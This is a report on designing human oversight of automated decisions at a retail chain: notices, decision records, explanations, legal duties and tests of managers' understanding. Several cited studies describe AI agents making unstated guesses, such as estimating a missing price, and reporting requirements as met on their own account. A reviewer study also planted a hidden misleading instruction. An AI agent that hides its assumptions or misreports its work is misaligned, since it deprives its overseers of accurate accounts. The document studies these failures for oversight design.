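Companies should be careful about treating approvals as consent to more automation. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. If a manager at the chain approves 50 orders in a row, the orders might be good enough to automate, or the manager might have stopped reading them. The chain needs to check the orders themselves before it removes the approval step.

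Letting managers write their own rules may not solve the problem. In the experiment on permission policies, people who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who decided about actions as they arose. The first sample had only 94 people, but the result suggests that the chain should supply sensible defaults instead of asking each manager to foresee which orders will matter.

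Prompts also fail when people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. More prompts would not have helped with either problem.

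### Limiting and coordinating interruptions

Capping the number of interruptions can protect managers' attention. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask Less, Ask Better* with AI agents handling customer-service tasks for simulated users. Without a limit, the agents asked about 2.8 questions per task. A limit of one to three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 36% to 73%, and the agents kept 86% to 94% of their score without a limit. The measure of attention counted each question and added a penalty if it was hard to read or unnecessary.

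Just telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the demand on attention by about 16% on average, compared with about 54% for the limits. With a strict cap, though, the agents completed their tasks somewhat less well. If the chain limits each manager to ten immediate notices a day, it should exempt notices about the rare order that could cause a very large loss.

Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each proposed question against a record of earlier answers, which reduced the demand on people's attention by another 13%. In their example, one agent asks a customer to confirm the only order on the account, which it could have looked up. Another proposes a replacement product, which only the customer can approve. The replenishment system should likewise check for a missing delivery record before asking a manager to recount the stock.

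The system can't keep searching for ever. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model how the value of searching falls with each failure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the delivery record exists, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it does. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance, because each failure makes it more likely that the record doesn't exist. At some point, asking the manager is better than searching again. If the system has other work to do, it can be better to ask early, since the manager can answer while that work continues.

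Deciding when to ask is harder when several systems may need the same manager. Wang and colleagues separate the losses from notifying a person, from the time they spend answering, and from the work that waits for them. They prove that no method that scores each task separately can always put the questions in the best order, because answering one question delays the rest. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 made-up sets of three or four tasks, its total losses were on average 18% to 31% lower than those of three common rules for deciding when to ask.

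At the chain, the pricing, replenishment and staffing software might each send ten notices a day, which is reasonable for one system but leaves the manager with 30. The chain needs a single queue and a single limit on notices across all three systems. A system should also withdraw a question if it finds the answer before the manager responds.

### Reversibility, novelty and total exposure

The interruption rule already accounts for reversibility because it counts only avoidable loss, which makes the timing of a notice crucial. If a supplier accepts changes until 10 a.m., a notice at 9 a.m. may save the full €500, but one at 11 a.m. saves nothing. If an order is final as soon as it is sent, a later notice can't reduce the loss, so the manager has to be told beforehand, either through a request for approval or through a notice that allows time for a veto.

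Managers need more notices in new situations than the estimated chance of error suggests, because the estimate is less reliable there. A 1% error rate on last year's scarves is a poor guide to errors with a new kind of glove, a new supplier or a new version of the policy. The chain could report the first 20 orders of each new kind, then move to a digest if the orders prove sound. Those notices also provide data for a better estimate.

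The rule can also fail when many small decisions share one mistake. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a software update has made 400 orders too large by €15 each. A notice about a single order would save about 4 cents on average, but one notice covering all 400, with €6,000 at stake, would save €15, well above the €4 it costs. The penny prices were a mistake of this kind, repeated across thousands of items. The chain should therefore add up spending by supplier, product group and policy version, and apply the rule to the totals as well. It could also alert someone after a run of failures. Anthropic's automated check, for example, calls in the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

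*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an AI agent's action may not be in the action itself. If a price cut on the coats triggers a replenishment order, for example, the order fits the recent sales rate, so a check on its size would find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, the system has to compare the order with the price cut.

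### Options for replenishment orders

The table applies these options to orders at the example chain. It assumes that managers catch half of the errors they see and that each notice costs €4. The error rates and losses are hypothetical.

| Order | What the manager gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usual quantity of scarves, with a 0.5% chance of a €500 mistake | Weekly digest | The chance of error is below 1.6% |
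| Three times the usual quantity, with a 6% chance of a €500 mistake, changeable until 10 a.m. | Immediate notice at 8 a.m. | It saves €15 on average and costs €4 |
| First order for a new kind of glove | Veto period until noon | There is little history, and a few hours' delay costs little |
| €20,000 of stock from overseas that the chain cannot return | Approval first | A mistake is permanent, and delivery takes weeks anyway |
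| More coats after a manager has cut the price to clear them | Approval first | The order may defeat the purpose of the cut |
| 400 small orders just after a software update | One notice for the whole batch | A shared mistake could cost €6,000 |
| A negative quantity | Nothing, unless it keeps happening | The system blocks the order and alerts the data team |

The chain keeps a record of every order in the table, including the blocked one. The right option can change even if the order stays the same. If the scarf supplier stopped accepting changes, an 8 a.m. notice about the triple order would come too late for the manager to change it, so the manager would need a veto period before the order went out.

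## What a notice and the record behind it should contain

A manager who gets a notice about an automated order has to decide, often within minutes, whether to leave the order alone. The notice should contain what the manager needs to make that decision. The rest belongs in the decision record, which the manager can open if something looks wrong or if somebody asks about it months later.

Some companies send no notice. *Transparency and Accountability*, a teaching text from Carnegie Mellon University, mentions several reports of hiring managers who didn't know that a screening tool was discarding many of their applicants. A vague notice can leave a manager almost as badly informed.

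### A notice about one order

Suppose a shop normally sells 75 scarves a week. The replenishment policy is to order enough for two weeks at last week's rate of sale, minus the scarves already in the shop or on order. With 25 in the shop, the usual order is 125. Last week the shop sold 200, so the system ordered 375. But 125 of those 200 went to a single customer, who may have been buying presents for a whole office. The chain sends this notice at 8 a.m.:

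| Line | Notice |
|---|---|
| What was done | Ordered 375 wool scarves for Shop 4 at 7:40 today, for €2,250 |
| What is unusual | This is three times the usual 125. One customer bought 125 of the 200 scarves sold last week |
| Policy | Two weeks' sales at last week's rate, minus stock in the shop and on order (version 12) |
| Data | 200 sold last week, 25 in the shop (counted on Sunday), none on order |
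| Expected effect | Two weeks' stock if sales stay at 200 a week. If they return to 75, about 250 too many, costing up to €500 |
| How to change it | Until 10:00 today: *One-off purchase, cut to 125* / *Other quantity* / *Cancel*. With no answer, the order stands |
| Who is responsible | Marta Klein, head of replenishment, extension 214 |

The top line gives a quantity, a place and a sum of money. Its tense shows whether the order has already gone to the supplier ("ordered") or the manager can still veto it ("will order at noon").

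The unusual feature comes next because it is the reason for the notice. The system can't determine whether the large purchase will happen again, but somebody in the shop probably knows. If the chain is only checking a random order, it should say so in the notice, or the manager will waste time looking for a problem.

The policy and data lines let the manager redo the calculation (2 × 200 − 25 = 375). If a black-box model had predicted the sales, the notice would give that figure and label it as a forecast. The notice includes the date of the stock count because the manager can trust a count from Sunday more than one from October.

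The expected effect should cover both what happens if the system is right and what happens if it is wrong. Each scarf costs €6 and sells for €4 in a clearance sale, so 250 surplus scarves would mean a loss of €500 if none sold at full price. That figure helps the manager judge how much effort the question deserves.

A clock time is a better deadline than "within two hours", which makes the manager work out when the two hours began. The correction also has to last. If the manager only reduced the quantity to 125, the policy would still use last week's 200 sales the next time it ran. With 25 scarves in the shop and 125 on order, it would calculate a shortfall of 250 and order that many more. The "One-off purchase" button prevents this by removing the 125 scarves from the sales rate as well as from the order.

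Here is a bad notice of the same order:

> Good news! Your AI stock assistant has optimised your scarf range to meet strong winter demand. Confidence: 94%. No action needed.

The manager doesn't learn how many scarves are coming or that they can be stopped. "Strong winter demand" isn't a faithful explanation, because the policy used a rate of sale and nothing about the season. The 94% could refer to the stock count, the forecast or the decision. "No action needed" is the worst part, since the chain sent the notice in case a person needed to act.

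A notice can also fail by including too much. The purchase of 125 scarves would be easy to miss in a list of 40 inputs. On a phone, the manager may see only one line before deciding whether to open the message, so this line should be something like "375 scarves ordered, three times the usual. Change by 10:00."

### The name at the bottom

The notice names a person because the manager may need to call someone before ten o'clock. The name may also affect how carefully people check. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that, in a study of more than 1,200 managers, participants found 18% fewer errors when researchers described an AI system as an employee. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. The effect appeared mainly in organisations that already treated AI as a member of staff, so it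 may not apply everywhere. Still, signing a notice "Sam, your stock assistant" has no obvious benefit that would justify the risk.

Researcher Emma Wiles recommends in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that every AI agent should have a human owner who answers for what it does wrong. The owner also needs the power to change or pause the policy, so that they can fix problems rather than just take the blame for them.

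The owner of the policy and the recipient of the notice are usually different people. If a shop manager was serving customers from eight until ten and didn't object, that doesn't count as approving 375 scarves. If the chain expects managers to check these notices, it should say so in their job description and give them the time. Otherwise, the head of replenishment remains responsible for any mistake that goes unchallenged.

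### The weekly digest

Most orders don't justify a notice of their own, and the manager sees them only in the weekly digest.

| Part | This week |
|---|---|
| Totals | 400 orders worth €60,000 (last week 390, worth €58,500). Managers changed 6 |
| Exceptions | Scarves, Shop 4: order cut from 375 to 125 after a one-off purchase. Gloves: supplier five days late, four orders affected |
| Shifts | Hats: 1,150 ordered for 1,000 sold. Before policy version 12, about 1,020 for every 1,000 sold |
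| Still open | Nine orders, which managers can change until Monday noon |
| Random check | Two ordinary orders, with all the lines of a full notice |

The line on hats is there because no individual notice would reveal the problem. Suppose the 1,150 hats came from 50 orders of 23, where 20 would have been enough. The three surplus hats in each order might lose the chain €6, too little to justify a notice. Across 50 orders, though, the loss is €300 a week, and it continues until somebody spots it.

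A shift like this could come from the new version of the policy or from a change in conditions. To find out which, the chain can run last week's data through the old version, version 11. If version 11 would have ordered 1,020 hats, the new version accounts for the other 130. If it would also have ordered about 1,150, something in the data has changed, such as the weather forecast, and the larger orders may be right.

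The totals are less informative, but they would have helped the hiring managers mentioned earlier. A line such as "312 people applied, and the screening tool rejected 280" would have shown them that the tool existed and given them a reason to ask how it screened applicants.

### Reviewing an agent that has taken many steps

The scarf order came from one short calculation, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps to place an order, such as searching several suppliers' websites, comparing prices and filling in a form. Few managers will read a log of every step, but a summary can leave out the step that went wrong.

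*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review the work of AI agents. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used AI agents before. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action and screenshots.

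The researchers first watched people use the existing system. Participants working with the agent got the wrong result in one of nine completed attempts to order a pizza, five of ten to collect recipes, and ten of twelve to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that recorded three items in the basket when there were two.

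The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the agent's finished answers were correct. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a short text with links to the evidence. The third, a specification, listed the requirements an answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the answer was wrong or unproven, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, almost nine minutes per answer, compared with six and a half for the others. Each kind of summary was tested on different questions, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the questions were.

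Many participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. An agent can open the right page on the right website and still copy the wrong price, and a flowchart of its steps doesn't show that error.

For the last study, the researchers added requirements and assumptions to the full log and linked each one to its evidence. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a question mark meant the result was unknown, and a red cross meant the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

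| | Ordinary display | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. They show that the new display didn't help participants catch any more errors. The two additional correct judgements came from right answers that participants no longer rejected. Participants caught errors about 15% faster with the new display but were considerably more confident when they missed one. With so few participants, the difference in speed could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence is only just distinguishable from chance.

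The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a tick. Participants also tended to check whatever was easiest, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Suppose an agent at the coat chain has been told to pay less than €5 a pair for gloves, including delivery, and finds a new supplier for 500 pairs. The gloves cost €4.60 a pair. The supplier's website doesn't give a delivery charge, so the agent assumes €100, which brings the price to €4.80 a pair. A summary with a green tick beside "Under €5 a pair" would hide the only uncertain number. A better summary would begin: "Delivery charge not found. The agent assumed €100. Above €200, the gloves cost more than €5 a pair."

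A summary of an agent's work should start with what the agent assumed or failed to find, and say how far each assumption could be wrong before the result changes. Participants in the studies particularly valued seeing assumptions and missing information. The summary should reserve ticks for requirements that a separate program has checked against the source, such as the supplier's confirmed invoice, and link to that source. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of summary helps readers catch more errors. The digest needs the same caution, because a tick beside "394 orders normal" could reassure a manager about orders that nobody has checked.

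### The decision record

Ordinary business software already keeps logs. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an audit trail, which lists what happened and when, from a decision trail, which also preserves the evidence, what the AI did with it and what the person reviewing it saw. For the scarves, an audit trail would contain an order for 375 at 7:40 and a change to 125 at 8:20. An auditor reading it could not tell whether the manager had a good reason or had simply guessed. This record is more useful:

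| Field | Entry for the scarf order |
|---|---|
| Decision | Order 375 scarves for Shop 4, sent at 7:40 |
| Data at the time | 200 sold last week, 25 in the shop, none on order |
| Policy | Version 12, with its settings |
| Calculation | 2 × 200 − 25 = 375. No limit applied |
| What the manager saw | Full text of the notice, delivered at 8:00, opened at 8:12 |
| What the manager did | Marked 125 sales as a one-off purchase at 8:20. New order: 125 |
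| Responsible | Head of replenishment for the policy, manager of Shop 4 for the change |
| Outcome, added later | 80 scarves sold the following week |

The record must keep the data as they stood when the system used them. If someone later finds that the shop had 60 scarves, not 25, the chain should add a dated correction and leave the original figure unchanged. Overwriting it would make the order look like the result of a bad policy when the cause was a wrong count. The outcome should also go in a separate field, because nobody could have known it at 7:40.

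The record should store the notice exactly as it appeared, rather than link to a template that someone may later change. The time of opening shows only that the notice was on a screen, not that the manager read or understood it.

If a language model contributed to the decision, the record also needs the model's version, its instructions and its full output, because the same question can produce different answers. For an agent, TechTarget adds a list of the systems the agent accessed, the rules it followed and the points where it waited for approval. Each assumption should have its own entry so that the chain can later find every order in which an agent guessed a delivery charge.

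Records of overrides can also help show whether human oversight is working. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* suggests asking whether the person accountable for AI decisions has ever overruled one. A year without overrides might mean that the system is excellent, that nobody checks its decisions, or that nobody dares to overrule them. The company can find out which by having someone independent review a sample of the decisions.

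These records also show how employees work, minute by minute. If managers learn that head office uses the opening times to rank them, they may open every notice immediately without reading it. Before it starts collecting the records, the chain should state who may see them and for what purpose.

### Employees who have to defend the decision

Sooner or later, someone who wasn't involved in a decision asks about it. A customer wants to know why a coat costs €60 in one shop and €80 in another, or an employee asks why they got no Saturday shifts on the rota. The person who has to answer often had no part in the decision.

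In *‘Let Me Explain’*, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025) followed experts at three companies where management had given an AI system decisions the experts used to make. They couldn't easily overrule the system but still had to explain its decisions.

At a large German bank, a system decided on loans and gave loan consultants a page of reasons for each refusal. One consultant said it had refused a customer with an above-average income and no debts because of an "unstable financial situation". Consultants didn't want to admit that they were puzzled, so they turned the screen away from the customer and gave plausible-sounding banking reasons, such as a new income threshold because of inflation. One consultant told a customer that he must have a bad entry in his credit history, and insisted on this even though the customer knew of none.

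Some customers took their business elsewhere. According to Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), an article from the same research, several had noticed that the consultants were unsure. A false reason also harms customers who believe it, because they may spend months trying to repair a credit history that has nothing wrong with it. The consultants kept to their method because they seldom saw the same customer twice and so heard few complaints.

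Experts at a plant-breeding company started out the same way. A machine had taken over sorting seeds, and when supply chain managers asked why it had rejected a batch, the experts blamed the seeds' colour or size without knowing whether the machine had used either. But these managers came back every week, and "colour" didn't help them decide which country to send a batch to. The experts began to study the machine's images and ran small projects comparing image features with how the plants grew. In time they could point to part of an image and say that some of the seeds might come up late, and the managers came to rely on the experts more.

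Recruiters at a consumer goods company took the opposite approach and showed managers the AI's scores, because senior managers had never thought much of the recruiters' own judgement. That worked until a manager asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad. The recruiters then spent four months working with developers on a new report, which compared each candidate with the company's high and low performers and suggested interview questions. Managers used it readily. One argued for hiring a candidate whose motivation he doubted, partly because she had the highest score.

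Mayer and colleagues studied whether people accepted the explanations, not whether the decisions were right. They don't report whether the recruiters' candidates did well in the job, and the recruiters chose the groups for comparison. At the seed company, managers sometimes used the sorters' explanations to refuse refunds to buyers who complained. The researchers studied only three companies, but they followed them for years and give a convincing picture of what people do when they must defend a decision they don't understand.

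The bank's consultants needed a reason they could use, and a way to say that they didn't know. A good record provides the reason. For a refused loan, it could include the smallest change that would have led to approval, in words a customer would recognise. For decisions that employees can't explain, the company has to let them send the decision back and promise the customer an answer by a certain date. A refusal that makes no sense to an experienced consultant may be an error, and the bank loses that warning when the consultant hides their confusion. Harvard Business Review's recommendations include making such questions an expected and rewarded part of the job, and arranging regular meetings between employees and the people to whom they explain decisions.

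The coat chain can use the same records to answer different people. It can tell the customer that a competitor near one shop is closing down and that the chain matched the competitor's prices there. The employee who got no Saturday shifts may learn that the rota system listed them as unavailable on Saturdays, and can correct the entry. An auditor will want a sample of decisions, the policy version behind each one, and proof that nobody edited the records afterwards.

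### What the law requires a company to explain

The rules below mostly protect people whose jobs, credit or other important interests depend on a decision. They don't require a retailer to explain a coat price or a scarf order to its own managers.

| Rule | What the company must be able to do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Let people know that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
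| EU AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 and 26 | Keep logs, interpret the output, and override or stop a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for most business uses |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain to an affected person what part a high-risk system played in a decision | 2 August 2026, on the most natural reading |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Explain how an automated decision used someone's personal data | Already in force |
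| California privacy regulations | Give notice before using an automated system for a significant decision, and explain it on request | 1 January 2027 |
| California employment regulations | Keep data from automated employment decisions for four years | 1 October 2025 |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants, judge whether a person is creditworthy, or allocate work according to employees' behaviour or personal traits. Systems that price coats or order scarves fall outside it. For high-risk systems, Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 13 requires instructions that let the company using the system interpret its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires employers to inform staff before using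 such a system at work, and to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the Slovenian regulator, both give 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses just listed. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until August 2028. The official text on EUR-Lex rewords several neighbouring articles but leaves Articles 12 to 14 and 26 unchanged, so companies can already design for them. Article 50 still applies from 2 August 2026, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains. That article matters to the coat chain if customers can talk to a chatbot.

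The date from which Article 86 applies is less certain. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests it has applied since August 2026. It would be risky for a company to rely on the argument that a right concerning high-risk systems means little before the rules for those systems begin. *Article 86* entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This holds even when a human made the final decision, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies. A record of what the reviewer saw and did is therefore part of the explanation.

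The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain under the GDPR. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her credit standing as insufficient. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. A counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result, may be appropriate. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

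Under that standard, an invented income threshold is not an explanation, even if it sounds plausible. A loan consultant can meet the standard only if the bank has kept an accurate account of the decision and given the consultant access to it.

California's privacy regulations cover automated systems that replace or substantially replace human judgement in decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. People can ask about the system's logic and how the company used its output, and in many cases they can opt out. A company avoids these duties if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If a manager approved 50 rejections in a row without opening one, the decision record would show it, and the manager would struggle to meet that test.

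## How to test whether managers understand the system

A company that relies on managers to review a system's decisions needs to know whether those managers understand what it shows them. Satisfaction surveys and adherence rates are easy to collect, but neither is good evidence of understanding.

### Why satisfaction, trust and adherence are poor tests

People can feel that they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would classify abstract curves. Highlights marked the part of each curve that had decided the answer, but for some participants the researchers moved the highlights partly off target. When only 70% of the highlight was in the right place, participants predicted correctly about 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet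 40% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When only 55% was in the right place, they predicted correctly about 53% of the time, and 37% agreed that they understood.

Stated trust is no better a test. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with an AI's help. Explanations made people more likely to adopt correct advice, but average trust was about 4.4 out of 7 with or without them. Sun found that self-reported reliance explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with an AI.

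Because adherence includes agreement the system didn't cause, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also measures how often people switch to the system's answer after first disagreeing. Suppose a manager prices 100 products and initially chooses the same price as the system on 60 of them. After seeing the system's prices, the manager switches to them on 20 of the other 40. The final prices match the system's on 80 products, so adherence is 80%, while the switching rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%. Neither measure takes into account whether the system's advice was right.

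Time spent on the screen can mislead too. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which students would drop out of university. Final decisions that took under two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took over 20 seconds, perhaps because people spent longer on the hard cases.

### Ask managers to predict the system

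A prediction test is a low-risk place to start, because no real decision depends on it. Managers practise on 20 past cases, learning after each one what the system recommended. They then predict its recommendations in 20 new cases, without feedback. Baer and colleagues used this format. The instructions should tell managers to predict the system's answer, not give their own opinion, as the instructions in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) did.

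About half of the new cases should be ones where the system recommends a price cut. If it recommended holding the price in 80% of them, a manager who always answered "hold" would score 80% without understanding the system.

Some cases should also expose common misreadings. Suppose a manager believes that the system holds the price of coats when sales are strong and cuts it when they are weak. That belief gives the right answer for the original coat forecast, but the wrong answer in both of these cases:

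| Case (1,000 coats in stock) | Forecast at €80 | Forecast at €60 | Manager predicts | System recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong sales | 700 | 1,000 | Hold | Cut (€60,000 against €59,000) |
| Weak sales | 400 | 520 | Cut | Hold (€38,000 against €36,000) |

The test should also ask managers to say what they think the system is doing. In a study by Baer and colleagues, 23 of the 51 people who saw fully accurate highlights predicted at least 16 of 20 cases correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern behind the AI's decisions. Some of the other 11 may have understood the pattern without being able to put it into words, so testers should ask a follow-up question before concluding that a manager who answers poorly is guessing.

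The test is worth running both with and without the explanation on the screen, because a manager who has to answer questions on the shop floor needs to remember the rule as well as be able to read it. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict an AI's classifications of wines or mushrooms. People who had learned from a decision tree were right about mushrooms 79% of the time when they could see the tree and 64% when they couldn't. People who had learned from numerical weights did about equally well either way.

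### Ask what would change the advice

Next, managers say what would change the system's recommendation. In the same study, participants had to change one attribute of a wine so that the AI would classify it differently. They succeeded 27% of the time after learning from a tree and 44% after learning from weights. These scores are lower than the prediction scores partly because guessing gets half of two-way predictions right, while a random change to a wine will usually fail.

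Inaccurate explanations may also have caused some of the failures. The trees and weights were simplified versions of the AI that matched it in 90% of the test cases, so a change that worked in the tree might not work in the AI. A company should test each manager's answer on both the explanation and the AI, and correct the explanation if the answer works only there.

For the coats, the questions could be:

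- How many coats would a cut to €60 have to sell before the system recommended it? (More than 980.)
- Would average weather change the advice? (No, if customers respond to a cut as before.)
- What if each leftover coat cost €15 to dispose of? (The system would recommend the cut, by €52,500 to €51,500.)
- What if a shop across the street began a closing-down sale? (Nothing would change until the sale affected the chain's own figures.)

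The last question matters most in practice, because it shows whether the manager knows what the system can't take into account.

### Plant errors and count the catches

A manager may predict the system's recommendations perfectly and still follow them when they are wrong. To test for this, the chain can take 100 old recommendations, put a known error into 20 of them and ask managers which they would challenge. The errors might include a stock count of 100 coats in a shop that received 1,000 last week, or an explanation that gives cold weather as the reason for holding the price.

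False alarms also matter. Suppose one manager challenges 14 of the 20 errors and 4 of the 80 sound recommendations, while another challenges 18 of the errors and 40 of the sound recommendations. The second manager catches more errors but also challenges half of the sound recommendations.

Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the incorrect answer, and 87% missed it. The instruction appeared in the study's easiest case. Everyone shown it had already chosen the right answer, and the AI agreed with them, so they had little reason to read on. The researchers concluded that they had designed the test badly. Participants generally spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. A planted error should therefore be one that would change the manager's decision if noticed, and the screen should contain enough information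 to find it.

Even a good rehearsal probably overstates how alert managers are at work, where errors may be far rarer than one in five. The chain can later plant an occasional error in real work, as long as managers know it does this and a program removes the error before any price or order takes effect. The chain also needs enough errors to estimate how often managers catch them. If they catch 8 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

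### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues define two measures that compare people's answers before and after they see the advice:

**Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person was wrong and switched to correct advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the advice was correct

**Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person was right and resisted wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong

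Here is an example with 110 such cases, before and after a company introduces a new explanation:

| | Old explanation | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice (80 cases) | 56 (0.70) | 64 (0.80) |
| Resisted wrong advice (30 cases) | 12 (0.40) | 9 (0.30) |
| Correct final decisions | 68 | 73 |

With the new explanation, managers correct eight more wrong answers and abandon three more right ones, for a net gain of five correct decisions. But if abandoning a right answer costs the company five times as much as failing to correct a wrong one, the three losses outweigh the eight gains, 15 to 8. The company breaks even if abandoning a right answer costs about 2.7 times as much.

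The result also depends on how often each situation arises. The new explanation raises one rate by 0.10 and lowers the other by 0.10, so with 80 cases of each it would gain eight correct decisions and lose eight. Rehearsals often contain far more wrong advice than real work does. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was right 86% of the time, but they picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. A company that includes extra wrong advice in its rehearsal should apply the two rates to the mix of cases its managers face at work.

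In that experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39% but did not clearly change relative self-reliance (72% without explanations and 69% with them). *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off like the one in the table. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-only explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

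A combined score can hide such a trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But they did not detectably help people tell right advice from wrong, and the gain seems to have come from people following the AI more in general.

### What these measures miss

Both measures leave out cases where the manager's first answer matches the system's, because nobody can tell whether the manager relied on the advice. Some of these cases are dangerous. The manager may want to hold the coats at €80, and the system may recommend the same, because the manager hasn't heard about the closing-down sale and the system has no data on it. Planted errors can cover these cases.

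The measures also treat every answer as right or wrong, which suits hotel reviews better than prices. For numerical answers, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point to "weight of advice", which measures how far a person moves towards the recommendation. A manager who first chose €60, saw advice to hold at €80 and settled on €70 has moved halfway. On the chain's forecast, though, that move earns €3,000 of the possible €4,000, so measuring the money earned is more useful.

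*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* measures how people rely on AI by comparing their results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose a manager and the system disagree on the prices of ten products. The system's price is better by €1,000 on six of them, and the manager's is better by €1,000 on the other four. The manager follows the system on seven products, but the system's price is better on only four of those seven.

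| How someone chooses between the two prices | Gain over always picking the worse price |
|---|---|
| Always the manager's price | €4,000 |
| What the manager actually does | €5,000 |
| Always the system's price | €6,000 |
| Best choice if following the system on exactly seven | €9,000 |
| Best choice on every product | €10,000 |

The manager falls €5,000 short of the best result. Of that, €1,000 comes from following the system seven times instead of six, and €4,000 comes from following it on the wrong products. This manager needs information that helps them tell the products apart, and advice to trust the system less would do little good.

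The same pattern appeared when the framework was used to reanalyse an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected overreliance, and participants did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. Before starting a trial, a company should check that its managers have relevant information that the system lacks.

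It is uncertain how well these measures work for managers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used participants without relevant expertise and seven used a simulated AI. Most studies of this kind also use single sessions and questions with known answers, and they focus more on overreliance than on underreliance.

### Compare decisions with and without the interface

A proper trial gives some managers the new interface, others the recommendation alone, and a third group no advice. The third group shows what the system adds. The company should randomize by manager rather than by product, because a manager who learns something from an explanation of coat prices may apply it to scarves.

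The number of managers needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.64 + 0.84)² × (SD ÷ d)²

where SD is how much scores vary between people and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Baer and colleagues expected an SD of 17.3 percentage points, so 50 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of 8.6 points. Detecting half that difference would take 200 per group. With only 20 managers per group, a company could expect to detect differences of about 14 points or more.

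A small pilot helps because the spread is easy to underestimate. Among people with fully accurate highlights, the SD was 23.7 points. An SD that large in both groups would require over 90 people per group.

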